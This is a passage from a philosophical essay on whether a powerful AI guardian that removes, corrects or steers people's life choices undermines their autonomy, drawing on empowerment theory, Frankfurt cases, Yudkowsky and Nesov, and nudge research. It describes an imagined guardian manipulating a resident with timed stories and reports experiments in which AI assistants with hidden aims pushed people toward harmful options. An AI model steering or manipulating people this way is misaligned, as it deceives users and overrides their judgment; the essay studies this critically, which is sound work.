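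Some options also take away later ones. Up to half of all smokers die from tobacco, and Schmidt argues that restricting smoking can therefore increase the freedom a person can expect over her whole life. Wall adds that enticing options draw people away from plans they would otherwise keep. A guardian that removed only a deadly addiction might leave people with more control over their lives. The argument is weaker for a way of life that is dangerous but not addictive, since a person can give it up.

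### Measuring options in bits

Computer scientists have a formal measure of options that avoids some of the problems with counting them. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a general way to tell artificial agents which situations to prefer. They noted that players of the board game Othello generally do better when they have more moves available. But counting actions is misleading, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. They instead proposed measuring how much information an agent's actions could carry about what the agent later perceives, a quantity they called empowerment.

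The idea comes from communication theory, in which a channel links a sender's signal to what a receiver gets. Here the agent's action a is the signal and the state s that it later perceives is the message received. The world determines p(s|a), the probability of each later state given each action. The agent's habits determine p(a), how often it takes each action. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much, on average, the later state reveals about the action:

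I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

where the sum runs over every action and state. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose each of the eight ways of life reliably leads to its own outcome, and a resident can tell the outcomes apart. The information is then greatest when she is equally likely to choose any of them, at log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After the guardian removes two, the maximum is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so Variant A lowers it by about 0.42 bits.

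In this simple case, empowerment ranks option sets as counting does, because the logarithm rises with the number of outcomes. The two methods differ when outcomes overlap. If she could not tell apart the outcomes of two of the eight ways of life, empowerment would count them as one, and she would start with log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Empowerment therefore handles near-copies, at least when she cannot tell them apart.

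Empowerment measures how much a person's choices affect the world, not what led her to make them, so it does not detect steering. The guardian could leave all six remaining ways of life open but arrange things so that a resident has a 90 per cent chance of picking the one it favours and a 2 per cent chance of picking each of the other five. Her empowerment would still be 2.58 bits, because the formula takes the maximum over every possible set of probabilities for her choices and ignores the actual ones. The information her choice actually carries would drop to about 0.7 bits, but that figure would not reveal steering either, since a resident who strongly preferred that life without any help from the guardian would produce the same number.

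Because of that maximum, an additional option can never lower empowerment, since the calculation can give an unwanted option a probability of zero. This is a mathematical version of the assumption that Dworkin attacks. Empowerment also depends on when we measure it. A resident deciding between eight lives has 3 bits, but if she chooses one that kills her, she has none afterwards. The guardian can cite her empowerment after the choice, while its critics can cite the 3 bits she had before it.

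Sen's objection also applies to empowerment, which counts walking and hopping as one outcome each because they are easy to tell apart, regardless of how much anyone values hopping. Removing two lives that nobody wants therefore lowers empowerment by 0.42 bits, the same amount as removing the only two that some resident could bear to live.

### Does it matter who closed the option?

Rankings of option sets usually don't account for how the set came about. Barberà and colleagues compare two men who cannot become footballers, one because of a physical handicap and the other because the state forbids black people to play. Both lack the same option, but we may well think the second man has lost more freedom.

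In his account of autonomy, Raz similarly thought that coercion can violate a person's independence even when it leaves her plenty of options, because it expresses contempt for her as someone who runs her own life. On this view, it matters that the guardian, rather than an earthquake, took away the two ways of life.

Wall is more sceptical. If a stranger says your car will be damaged if you park in a certain space, you have the same reason to park elsewhere whether he is threatening you or warning you about building work overhead. Wall does allow that unjustified interference makes the remaining options worse to some degree, because a person now pursues them under that interference. The effect depends on how close the interferer is to her life. It would be large for a spouse or an employer, but very small for the distant government of a large modern society.

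A guardian that only follows published rules looks more like the distant government, so on Wall's account its extra harm would be small. I doubt this is quite right. Few governments decide which entire ways of life are possible, and a resident may feel the guardian's presence in her life much as she would an employer's. But even if Wall underestimates the insult, it is a different harm from having too few options, and adding options would not repair it.

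### When one option counts for more than one

The greatest harm from variant A may fall on a few people. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around his family farm. When market pressure drives such farms out of business, he can still choose among many other jobs, and his range of options may be adequate by any general standard, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall calls an option vital if a person must have access to it in order to live the life they have chosen. Raz had made the same point about commitments, that the longer and more deeply someone has pursued a project, the less able she is to replace it with another.

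The following table compares two versions of variant A. In one, the lost ways of life are nearly identical to two that remain. In the other, all eight ways of life are distinct, and one of the lost ones is vital to a particular resident.

| Way of judging | Lost lives are copies | A lost life is vital to her |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy as psychology alone | No loss | No direct loss |
| Raz's adequate range | Probably no loss | Her range may no longer be adequate |
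| Counting, as in Pattanaik and Xu | Eight options become six | Eight options become six |
| Non-specific value, as in Carter | Little loss | Some loss, even for people who never wanted that life |
| Empowerment, as in Klyubin and colleagues | No loss if she cannot tell the outcomes apart | 3 bits become 2.58 |
| Vital options, as in Wall | Little loss | She may no longer live on her own terms |

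I think the last row matters most for autonomy. When two residents lose the same two ways of life, one may hardly notice while the other loses the work, friends and plans of thirty years. Counting options can also understate the importance of an option that is unlike any other or that many others depend on.

It also matters whether people have already taken up the option. Schmidt holds that taking an option away reduces freedom more than withholding one people have never had. A guardian could therefore reduce the harm of variant A by closing the mountains only to newcomers, which would spare people who had already built their lives around climbing. It would not help a child born the following year who would have loved the mountains, though she may never know what she is missing.

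## Does a choice count if the system corrects what follows from it?

Under variant B (correction), the residents still have the six ways of life that variant A left them, so a resident who wants to farm can. But the guardian also has a plan for how things should turn out, and it corrects the outcome when her choices would lead to a different one. If her farm is about to fail, the guardian provides money. If her cousin gambles away a house, it soon provides another. The guardian hasn't overruled either of them, but it has weakened the connection between what they do and what happens to them.

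### The $250 gift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated this problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009). In his example, an extremely powerful AI forecasts that a person, left alone, will make $999,750. It wants her to make at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she then earns the $999,750 as she would have anyway. How much of this did she do by her own strength?

Yudkowsky has two imaginary voices debate the question. The first says that she made 99.975 per cent of the money. The second asks what would have happened if she had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen that too and given her the full $1,000,000. On this view, she never really controlled the outcome, because she would have ended up with a million dollars either way.

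Let e stand for what she earns herself. Under the AI's policy, her total is the larger of her earnings and the target:

max(e, 1,000,000)

The second voice compares this with an AI that gives her a million dollars whatever she does, which makes her total:

1,000,000 + e

| She earns | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
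| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Below the target, an extra dollar of earnings raises her total by a dollar under the flat gift but by nothing under the top-up. The flat gift therefore leaves more of the outcome to her. The second voice says the more generous AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less." This is true even if she earns $999,750, when the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up.

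Welfare systems show the same contrast on a smaller scale. A benefit that raises everyone's income to a fixed minimum works like the top-up, and people just below the minimum gain nothing by working more. An unconditional income, which one of Yudkowsky's commenters recommends, works like the flat gift.

### Did her work make any difference?

The first voice can reasonably reply that the AI gave her $250 and left, so she would have had $250 if she had then stopped working.

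The second voice answers with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller sum beside it. People who take only the closed box reason that the forecast matches whatever they decide. Similarly, the second voice says, a person who decided to be idle would have been forecast to be idle and given a million dollars.

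The two voices disagree about what to hold fixed. If she earns e and the gift is g, her total is e + g. The first voice keeps g at $250 and asks what would have happened if she had worked less. The second lets g change with the forecast, so that g = 1,000,000 − e whenever she earns less than the target. Working less then doesn't change her total.

Variant B mostly avoids this puzzle because a guardian that corrects results can wait to see them. If it tops up her account on the last day of the year, she can be idle all year and still get a million dollars, whatever view one takes of Newcomb's problem.

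One commenter sided with the first voice, arguing that we should measure the AI's help by how much she would have made without it. That is a fair way to judge who produced the money, but it is a poor measure of control, since a person can do nearly all the work even when doing less would not have lowered the total.

The second voice's view also has an odd implication. Suppose an AI gives her a million dollars because it foresees her earnings and wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She receives the same gift and ends up with the same total as under the flat gift, but the second voice thinks this AI has constrained her more. The first voice finds that alarming and asks how a well-meaning AI is supposed to help anyone who cares about the exact reasoning behind its gifts. The second voice replies that it wouldn't care who cured cancer, as long as somebody did, but that making one's own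 way in life is valuable partly for the process itself.

Another commenter suggested more simply that what matters is how the AI would have acted if she had worked more or less. One AI would have let her total rise and fall with her work, and the other would have adjusted its gift to keep the total the same. This seems right, so she needs to know only the AI's policy, not its private reasoning. She can't learn the policy from her bank balance, because both AIs leave her with $1,999,750. She would have to compare herself with neighbours who worked less, or read a rule that the guardian had published and kept to.

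### How much correction is too much?

The top-up has no effect on anyone who earns more than the target, so the level of the target matters a great deal. If someone could earn anything from nothing to $2,000,000, a target of $1,000,000 makes the lower half of that range irrelevant to her total, but a target of $20,000 affects only the lowest 1 per cent. Unemployment benefit and mountain rescue work like the lower target, and few people feel that they have lost control of their lives because they would be rescued if they broke a leg. A low floor can even give people more control, since people who have lost everything have few choices left.

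Variant B, as defined, is harsher than the top-up because the guardian corrects results both up and down to match its plan. If the plan specified $1,000,000, she would get that sum however much she earned. If the plan also covered everything else she cared about, all six ways of life would lead to the same outcome. She would still have six options, but her empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later, would fall from 2.58 bits to zero.

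Few corrections would be so complete, because most choices have several results. Suppose a resident's novel sells badly and the guardian arranges for more buyers. Her income no longer depends on the book, but she still wrote it and is still responsible for its faults. Correction does more damage when it replaces the result she was acting for. A surgeon might not mind if the guardian evened out her pay, but if it saved every patient she operated on, her skill would make no difference to any of them.

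The opening post of *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022), a discussion among people who work on or follow AI alignment, describes two views of life with a superior system and doesn't settle on either. On the first, human control would be an illusion. If an AI can predict people better than they predict themselves and can bring about whatever it wants, their choices are in some sense fake, and a friendly AI could at most preserve the experience of choosing. On the second, people could stay in charge if they limited the AI's power or shielded their decision-making from it well enough. A commenter replied that the difference depends on how much slack the AI leaves. An AI that left none would make someone sip water at 10:04:22 if that were even a billionth of a per cent better than sipping three seconds later. But an AI that could do this need not have any preference about when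 people drink water. The reply is convincing, because a system that can bring about any outcome doesn't have to choose one in every case.

Another commenter imagined an AI that limited how well it could predict people, out of respect for their dislike of feeling predetermined. With only a rough forecast, the AI couldn't use gifts made in advance to cancel out a person's efforts exactly. But the limit wouldn't help against a guardian that waits to see what happens and then corrects it.

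### Rules instead of rescues

Yudkowsky identifies two dangers in help from someone much stronger. The help may be so strong that it breaks the links between a person's choices and the outcomes she wants. Or she may believe the help is so reliable that she no longer feels any pressure to use her own strength. Some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds are in the second position, because they still have things they could do but not enough reason to do them.

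A guardian might try to avoid the second danger by saying it won't help and then helping anyway. Yudkowsky says this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke as heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more successfully, but he thinks people can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky meant that two people with identical brain states could have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky did, because by "fun" he meant a good life, not a feeling. In his example, a person who loves someone real is better off than a person who unknowingly loves a puppet. Secret correction is a loss on this view, but not if only experiences matter.

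Yudkowsky's own proposal is that a superior system could give people a world with better rules and then leave individual cases alone. He draws the idea from the law, where courts follow precedent even when a later judge knows more than an earlier one. The usual reason is predictability, which lets people sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. The system's rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use them for their own purposes. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build wings for their aeroplanes instead of praying for them to stay up.

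Another commenter saw the same advantage in fixed rules for government help, such as a set payment each week for a set number of weeks. The commenter preferred these rules to having an official decide how much each person deserves, or whether money would only encourage her to laze around the house.

Yet max(e, 1,000,000) is also a stable rule that anyone can understand. A guardian could publish it and apply it to everyone, and most people's earnings would still make no difference to what they end up with. So the rules must also let results vary with what people do. Variant A meets this condition, since the guardian removes two ways of life and then leaves alone whatever follows from the other six. But one commenter would have rejected even this, wanting "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had designed. That objection is about who makes the rules, so making them stable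 doesn't resolve it.

### Could anyone understand the rules?

A rule against unwanted suffering is more complex than gravity. A commenter objected that the improvements people would want depend on complicated human ideas, so the rules might be complex enough to need an intelligence to apply them. People would then live in a world run by an alien mind, even if a fairly friendly one. The commenter thought such a system might be better if it seemed like a person, because people are good at predicting other people.

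Yudkowsky replied that a rule can be predictable without being simple in any absolute sense. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but we can often guess the verdict because we reason in much the same way. We also don't need to understand how the system arrived at its rules, as long as we can understand the rules themselves. A system that understood people well could make understandable rules a requirement of the design.

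He admits that existing law fails this test, since nobody can know all of it. He would like a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read the whole law in a month while getting a full night's sleep. Another commenter answered that a legal system has to choose between unambiguous rules, which need complicated language, and rules that ordinary people can follow. If it chooses the second kind, someone has to settle the unclear cases.

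The guardian faces a serious difficulty in setting stable limits. "Nobody may climb above 6,000 metres" is easy to follow, but it will forbid some safe climbs and permit some deadly ones. "Nobody may live too dangerously" fits the guardian's purpose better, but the residents then have to wait for the guardian to rule on each case, and stable rules were supposed to replace that kind of intervention.

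### The intervener who never acts

One possible defence of a guardian in variant B is that it often has nothing to correct. When a resident chooses what the guardian had already planned, she acts as she would have without it. A well-known thought experiment supports part of this defence.

Most philosophers once accepted that nobody can deserve moral praise or blame for an action he could not have avoided. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that they were wrong. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black watches Jones and can tell what he is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will stop him with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct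 interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. A suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

Jones had no alternative, but it would be strange to excuse him. Frankfurt argues that Black plays no part in explaining what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black. In Frankfurt's view, being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the only reason he acted.

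Some critics of the example say that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have given the sign that would have set Black off. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* replies that such a sign comes before any decision and has no moral importance of its own. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the example is incoherent, because nothing that a mechanism forced on Jones could count as his action. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy argues that an intervener who stands ready to help can affect what a person is capable of even without intervening, so we can't assume that Black's presence leaves Jones's capacities unchanged. A sailor who dares to cross a bay only because a rescue boat is waiting seems to have gained something from the boat, even if it never leaves the harbour.

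Alvarez's objection doesn't apply to variant B. Black would change the decision itself, whereas the guardian lets the decision stand and changes the results. In that respect, the guardian is gentler than Black. A resident remains responsible for a cruel or generous decision even if the guardian later cancels its effects.

However, a person can be responsible for a decision without having control over their life. Frankfurt concedes that which action Jones performs "is not up to him". In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer writes that "you can be in charge without being in control." In his version of the case, Jones has a brain implant that would have made him vote for Reagan if he had been about to vote for Carter. Jones votes for Reagan unprompted, so the vote expresses his character, though no other vote was possible. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), Fischer calls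 the kind of control Jones has "guidance control". Jones lacks regulative control, which requires real alternatives, but Fischer thinks moral responsibility doesn't require regulative control.

Governing one's own life seems to need some regulative control, meaning the power to make things go differently. Suppose someone like Black, in Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment, would intervene whenever a woman was about to make a decision he didn't want. She always happens to choose what he wants, so he never intervenes. She could fairly take praise or blame for each decision, but she had no influence over which life she led.

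Such luck would also be rare. If a resident had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the guardian's plan on each of 100 separate decisions, the chance that the guardian would never need to correct her would be about 0.6 per cent. Even if it was unlikely to step in on any one decision, it would almost certainly do so at some point in her life.

Another of Fischer's examples, which he credits to the philosopher Carl Ginet, is closer to correction. A man wrongly believes that he could stop the rain by saying a prayer, and he decides not to say it. Nothing he did could have stopped the rain, but that fact played no part in his decision. By Frankfurt's reasoning, he would seem to be responsible for failing to stop the rain, which is absurd. We can blame him only for not trying. A resident who idles through the year under the top-up is in a similar position. She is responsible for her idleness,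 but she can hardly take credit for avoiding poverty, because the guardian has made it impossible for her to end the year with less than a million dollars.

### Is a superior system just more physics?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, thinks people worry too much about losing their agency to a superior system. The laws of physics already govern every movement a person makes, and we still say that she decides what to do. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), Nesov argues that a superintelligence is no different in principle. It might know what she will do, or even carry out her actions for her, and she could still be the one who decides. Agency requires her to influence her actions, which she can still do when something else influences them too.

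Nesov's earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), tests this with a prediction. Suppose a superintelligence shows you a formal proof of what you are about to do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, which makes it wrong. The proof could determine your behaviour only if you were someone who obeys such proofs. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to show you a proof. It could work out what to tell you to make you choose what it wanted, much as you can boil water by putting a kettle on a lit stove, without directing each molecule.

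Nesov accepts that outside influences can change people so deeply that their decisions are no longer their own, and proposes a test for this. Nesov starts with every possible history of a person's life, under every possible set of influences, and discards those in which something rewrites her brain or a highly skilled manipulator gets hold of her. In the rest, she meets ordinary influences, or her thinking improves in mild and harmless ways. What she decides across these histories shows which decisions are legitimately hers. Nesov wants her own decisions within the histories to settle most of the hard questions, including which histories count and how to combine them. The superintelligence can't make these decisions for her, because a decision it had shaped would fail the test.

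In variant B, the test is whether a resident would have chosen to have her results corrected if no guardian had been around to influence her. Many people would probably choose a low floor, just as they buy insurance, but far fewer would choose to have all their successes and failures evened out.

But a resident could not run this test herself. The guardian would have to imagine the histories and report what she decided in them, so she would be relying on the system whose influence she wanted to check. Nesov says that a person retains her influence even if she exists only within histories that a superintelligence imagines, but that kind of influence would do little for a resident who wants to run her own farm this year.

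The comparison with physics also fails once the system starts correcting results. Gravity doesn't pull harder on a climber because she has trained, but a guardian that offsets results responds to what people do in order to cancel its effects. Nesov has shown at most that a resident's decisions can remain hers in a world that a superintelligence runs, and variant B leaves her decisions alone while removing much of their effect. In another post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov allows for something like this worry, and expects that a superintelligence looking after humanity as well as possible would leave enough problems unsolved for people to still set themselves meaningful challenges.

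A commenter on the 2025 argument thought Nesov had missed a more likely threat, that people will defer to the AI and stop developing their own skills. If resisting a short-term urge is a skill, people who never need to practise it may never acquire it. Nesov replied that the argument addressed a different claim, that human decisions naturally become unnecessary once a superintelligence exists, which leaves the commenter's concern unanswered. A resident whose guardian repairs every bad bargain has little reason to learn how to recognise one, so her decisions could get worse every year even if they remain entirely her own.

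## Does steering people among the remaining options undermine their autonomy?

Under variant C (steering), the guardian leaves six ways of life open and every resident chooses among them, but it arranges the choice so that most residents choose the one it wanted for them.

The usual terms for this kind of influence come from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including the order and wording of the options. A nudge is any part of that setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, placing fruit in front of chocolate cake is a nudge, but taxing the cake isn't, because the tax raises its price.

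### Who ends up where

A default is what happens to someone who does nothing. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that changed the default in its pension plan. Before the change, employees had to sign up, and 49 per cent did. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees unless they declined, and 86 per cent were in the plan.

Suppose that everyone who would sign up unprompted also stays in when enrolled automatically. Then out of every 100 employees, 49 save whether or not the company enrols them, 14 don't save in either case, and 37 save only if the company enrols them. Employees can choose to save or not under both rules, and any of the 37 could switch by filling in a form, so the company changed only which option took no effort.

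The guardian could steer people toward a way of life by setting a default. At eighteen, each resident might receive a form listing six ways of life, with farming already ticked. Someone who has always wanted to fish will change it. Someone who is undecided or busy will become a farmer, though she would have become a fisher if the guardian had ticked fishing instead.

A person can easily reverse a pension default the following month. A resident who has farmed by default for ten years is still allowed to switch to fishing, but switching would now be very hard because she has land, debts and friends who farm.

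### The case for arranging choices

Thaler and Sunstein defend steering by arguing that people who know what they want can still have it. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that nudges leave human agency intact because they don't compromise freedom of choice. He adds that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. A form has to list its boxes in some order, and a cafeteria has to put something at the front. A company that enrols employees in a pension only if they sign up has also set a default, which leaves 37 in every 100 without one.

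Sunstein is right that some arrangement is unavoidable, but the guardian needn't choose one that favours the life it prefers. It could set no default and require people to choose, or let the residents vote on the default. It could also choose the default at random. Chance would then settle how some people live, which is hardly self-government, but nobody would have planned their lives for them. Requiring a choice seems best for a way of life, since most people have some view about how they want to live. It is less attractive for a pension fund, which many people would happily let someone sensible pick.

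Thaler and Sunstein also say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. This standard limits the nudger when a smoker wants to quit. But an undecided eighteen-year-old has no settled judgment to consult, so the guardian would have to work out what she would think if she were fully informed and unbiased. The economist Robert Sugden objects that this is paternalism after all, because the nudger supplies the judgment. Sunstein disagrees, but the objection has more force against a guardian that nobody else is clever enough to check.

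### Going around a person's judgment

In an influential 2010 criticism of nudges, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that nudges barely affect freedom of action. They are concerned about autonomy, which they describe as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) reproduces the main passages of their criticism.

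They compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan, and her staff save more mainly because they have an option they lacked before. The other uses what she knows about the limits of her employees' decision-making to design a plan that gets them to save more without thinking about it. Her employees may be glad of the money, but their saving reflects her tactics as well as their own view of what to do.

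Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work, and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" on the screen during popular television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts. A driver may resent the law, but she knows why she is buckling up and has decided to do it, whereas the viewer doesn't know why she went to find her toothbrush. If they are right, variant A, which openly removes options, could interfere less with people's judgment than a gentler system that removes nothing but steers them.

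They don't condemn every nudge. They accept that if some framing would have swayed a person anyway, deliberately picking the frame arguably doesn't make the choice any less that person's own. They also approve of cooling-off periods and required choices, which counter haste without pushing anyone towards a particular option. But they insist that deliberately shaping someone's choices still imposes one agent's will on another, even when an accidental arrangement would have had just as much influence.

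Imagine two cafeterias with the same layout, one designed to sell fruit and the other arranged by a porter in a hurry. Customers in both have the same thoughts and choose the same food, so it is unclear how one group could be less autonomous. The difference appears only over time, if customers change their habits. When they start reaching past the fruit, the porter's layout stays the same, but the designer moves the fruit. Customers in the designed cafeteria are therefore dealing with someone who responds to their resistance.

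### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a resident is leaning towards fishing, but the guardian wants her to farm. It could use rational persuasion, showing her the accident figures for both and arguing that farming is safer. This gives her reasons that she can check and reject. Or it could coerce her by threatening to take her house if she fishes. She would then have no acceptable alternative, though she would know why she was giving in.

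Or the guardian could notice that she sleeps badly after storms and send her true stories about drowned fishers on those nights. She takes up farming and believes she simply stopped liking the sea.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would call this manipulation, meaning hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They write mainly about online services and argue that manipulation can cost people money but harms their autonomy more deeply. Their account explains why the resident would feel tricked if she learned about the timing, even if farming suited her better. She would discover that the storm and her bad night had been part of somebody's plan that she never had the chance to take into account.

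Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden, since a blatant guilt trip still seems manipulative. Those who think it must be hidden can answer that a person who recognizes a guilt trip can weigh it like any other pressure. If she gives in, she acts for a reason that is her own, even if it is a bad one. This seems correct for a single guilt trip from a relative, but it is less convincing if the pressure comes every day from a system with precise information about what makes her feel guilty.

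The influence in these examples works on a weakness, whether or not it is hidden. But Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well, and that this creates its own problem, because a designer can rely on people to guide themselves competently towards the designer's ends. The guardian might know a hundred true and relevant facts about the six ways of life and show a resident the five most likely to lead her to choose farming. She reads them carefully and draws a sensible conclusion. Asking whether she deliberated won't reveal anything wrong, because the guardian steered her by choosing the facts before she began.

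### Steering that adapts to each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for steering that a computer personalises and keeps updating. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything. But the hump slows everyone, even ambulances, while the app follows each car and the surrounding traffic. If the driver ignores a turn, it works out a new route.

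The driver benefits from this because she typed in the destination. In variant C the guardian picks the destination, and the usual defence of defaults, that anyone can tick another box, becomes much weaker. A paper form has no further effect once a resident has changed it, but an adaptive guardian can learn from her refusal and try something else next week. The usual defence establishes only that she could easily resist any particular attempt. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of moving her, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 works is about 92 per cent.

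Yeung also stresses scale. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, but one change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of people at once. When she wrote, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only about 300, so the ranking largely determined what people saw of their friends.

### Does it help to tell people?

The guardian could announce what it is doing. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the manager has put the healthier food where customers are more likely to choose it, because many of them want to eat healthily but find it difficult. She grants that this may resolve the problem of secrecy, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, though the residents would have to leave their community. But she expects the sign to undermine the nudge's effect, and cites Luc Bovens's remark that the psychological mechanisms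 behind nudges "work best in the dark".

Experiments mostly suggest that steering people does not undermine their autonomy. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical document about their end-of-life medical care, with some options already selected. The defaults still influenced people's choices when they were told about them, either beforehand or afterwards with a chance to revise. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, likewise reports that disclosure makes no difference to how susceptible people are to a nudge, but that whether they already wanted the option does.

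A ticked box probably won't turn a committed fisher into a farmer, but it is more likely to sway a resident who is undecided. If a default works equally well when the guardian announces it, it doesn't depend on deceit, and the complaint about hidden influence is much weaker. But the announcement doesn't protect residents from that influence, since a resident can read the notice, understand it and become a farmer anyway. The notice gives her the knowledge she would need to complain, which is useful only if someone is required to consider her complaint.

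Personalised steering is also much harder to disclose than a cafeteria layout. A full account of how a system uses people's data would overwhelm them, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Yeung cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter online. She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A social network would need users' specific consent to fill their feeds with posts favouring certain candidates, and even a frank notice would achieve little if nobody read it.

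Letting residents turn off the steering would do more for their autonomy than a notice would. The guardian could let any resident see the six options in random order, with all the facts and none preselected. Even residents who never used this setting would benefit, because they could compare their lives with those of people who had chosen without steering.

### How strong is steering?

Stéphanie Mertens and colleagues published the best-known estimate of nudging's effect in 2022. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, combined 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The average effect was d = 0.43, meaning that nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. If results in each group follow a bell curve, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67 per cent of the un-nudged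 group, compared with 50 per cent if nudges had no effect.

However, journals tend to publish successes. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Their title is easy to misread as a finding that nudges in general have no effect. The evidence did favour no effect for nudges that only provide information, but for all nudges together, the data fitted a small effect and no effect about equally well. The result was also inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, where the corrected estimate was 0.12 and the interval ran as high as 0.43. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi,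 Higney and colleagues, 2022), a separate reply to Mertens, singles out defaults as one of the few likely exceptions to its title.

Later work has pooled the meta-analyses but has not settled the dispute. An abstract in New Economics Papers (2025) reports a corrected average effect of 0.063, which is small but distinguishable from zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants, whose corrected average was not distinguishable from zero.

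In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government hoped by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 people in every 1,000. The average in a comparison set of academic papers was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small studies. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary practice because it includes the nudges that failed.

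These averages give little reason to think that a typical government letter undermines anyone's autonomy. They are much weaker evidence about variant C. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that averages of this kind are often meaningless, because they include invalid tests and combine results that can't sensibly be compared. The pension default changed the choices of 37 people in 100. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average for 14 default effects at d = 0.58, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00. A guardian would have no reason to use the average nudge, because it could try thousands and keep whatever worked on each resident.

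A system can also steer people through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The more persuasive models succeeded largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models' influence therefore depended partly on people's willingness to consider evidence, which is close to Parmer's worry about steering people who reason well.

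Other results suggest that tailoring an argument to a person can make it more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

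In the experiment closest to variant C, Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant to help them make choices about money or personal conflicts. Some of the assistants had a hidden aim of pushing people towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62 per cent of the people with a manipulative assistant shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36 per cent of those with a neutral one. The decisions were hypothetical and the groups small, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the participants all had the same options, and the assistant's hidden aim made a large difference to which one they favoured. AI models have also become much more capable since these experiments.

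### Feeling in control

In *Experiencing Default Nudges* (2021), Patrik Michaelsen and colleagues asked people about choices they had just made and found little sign that a default had made anyone feel less autonomous. This is evidence against the idea that people experience nudges as an insult, but it doesn't show whether they were in fact less autonomous.

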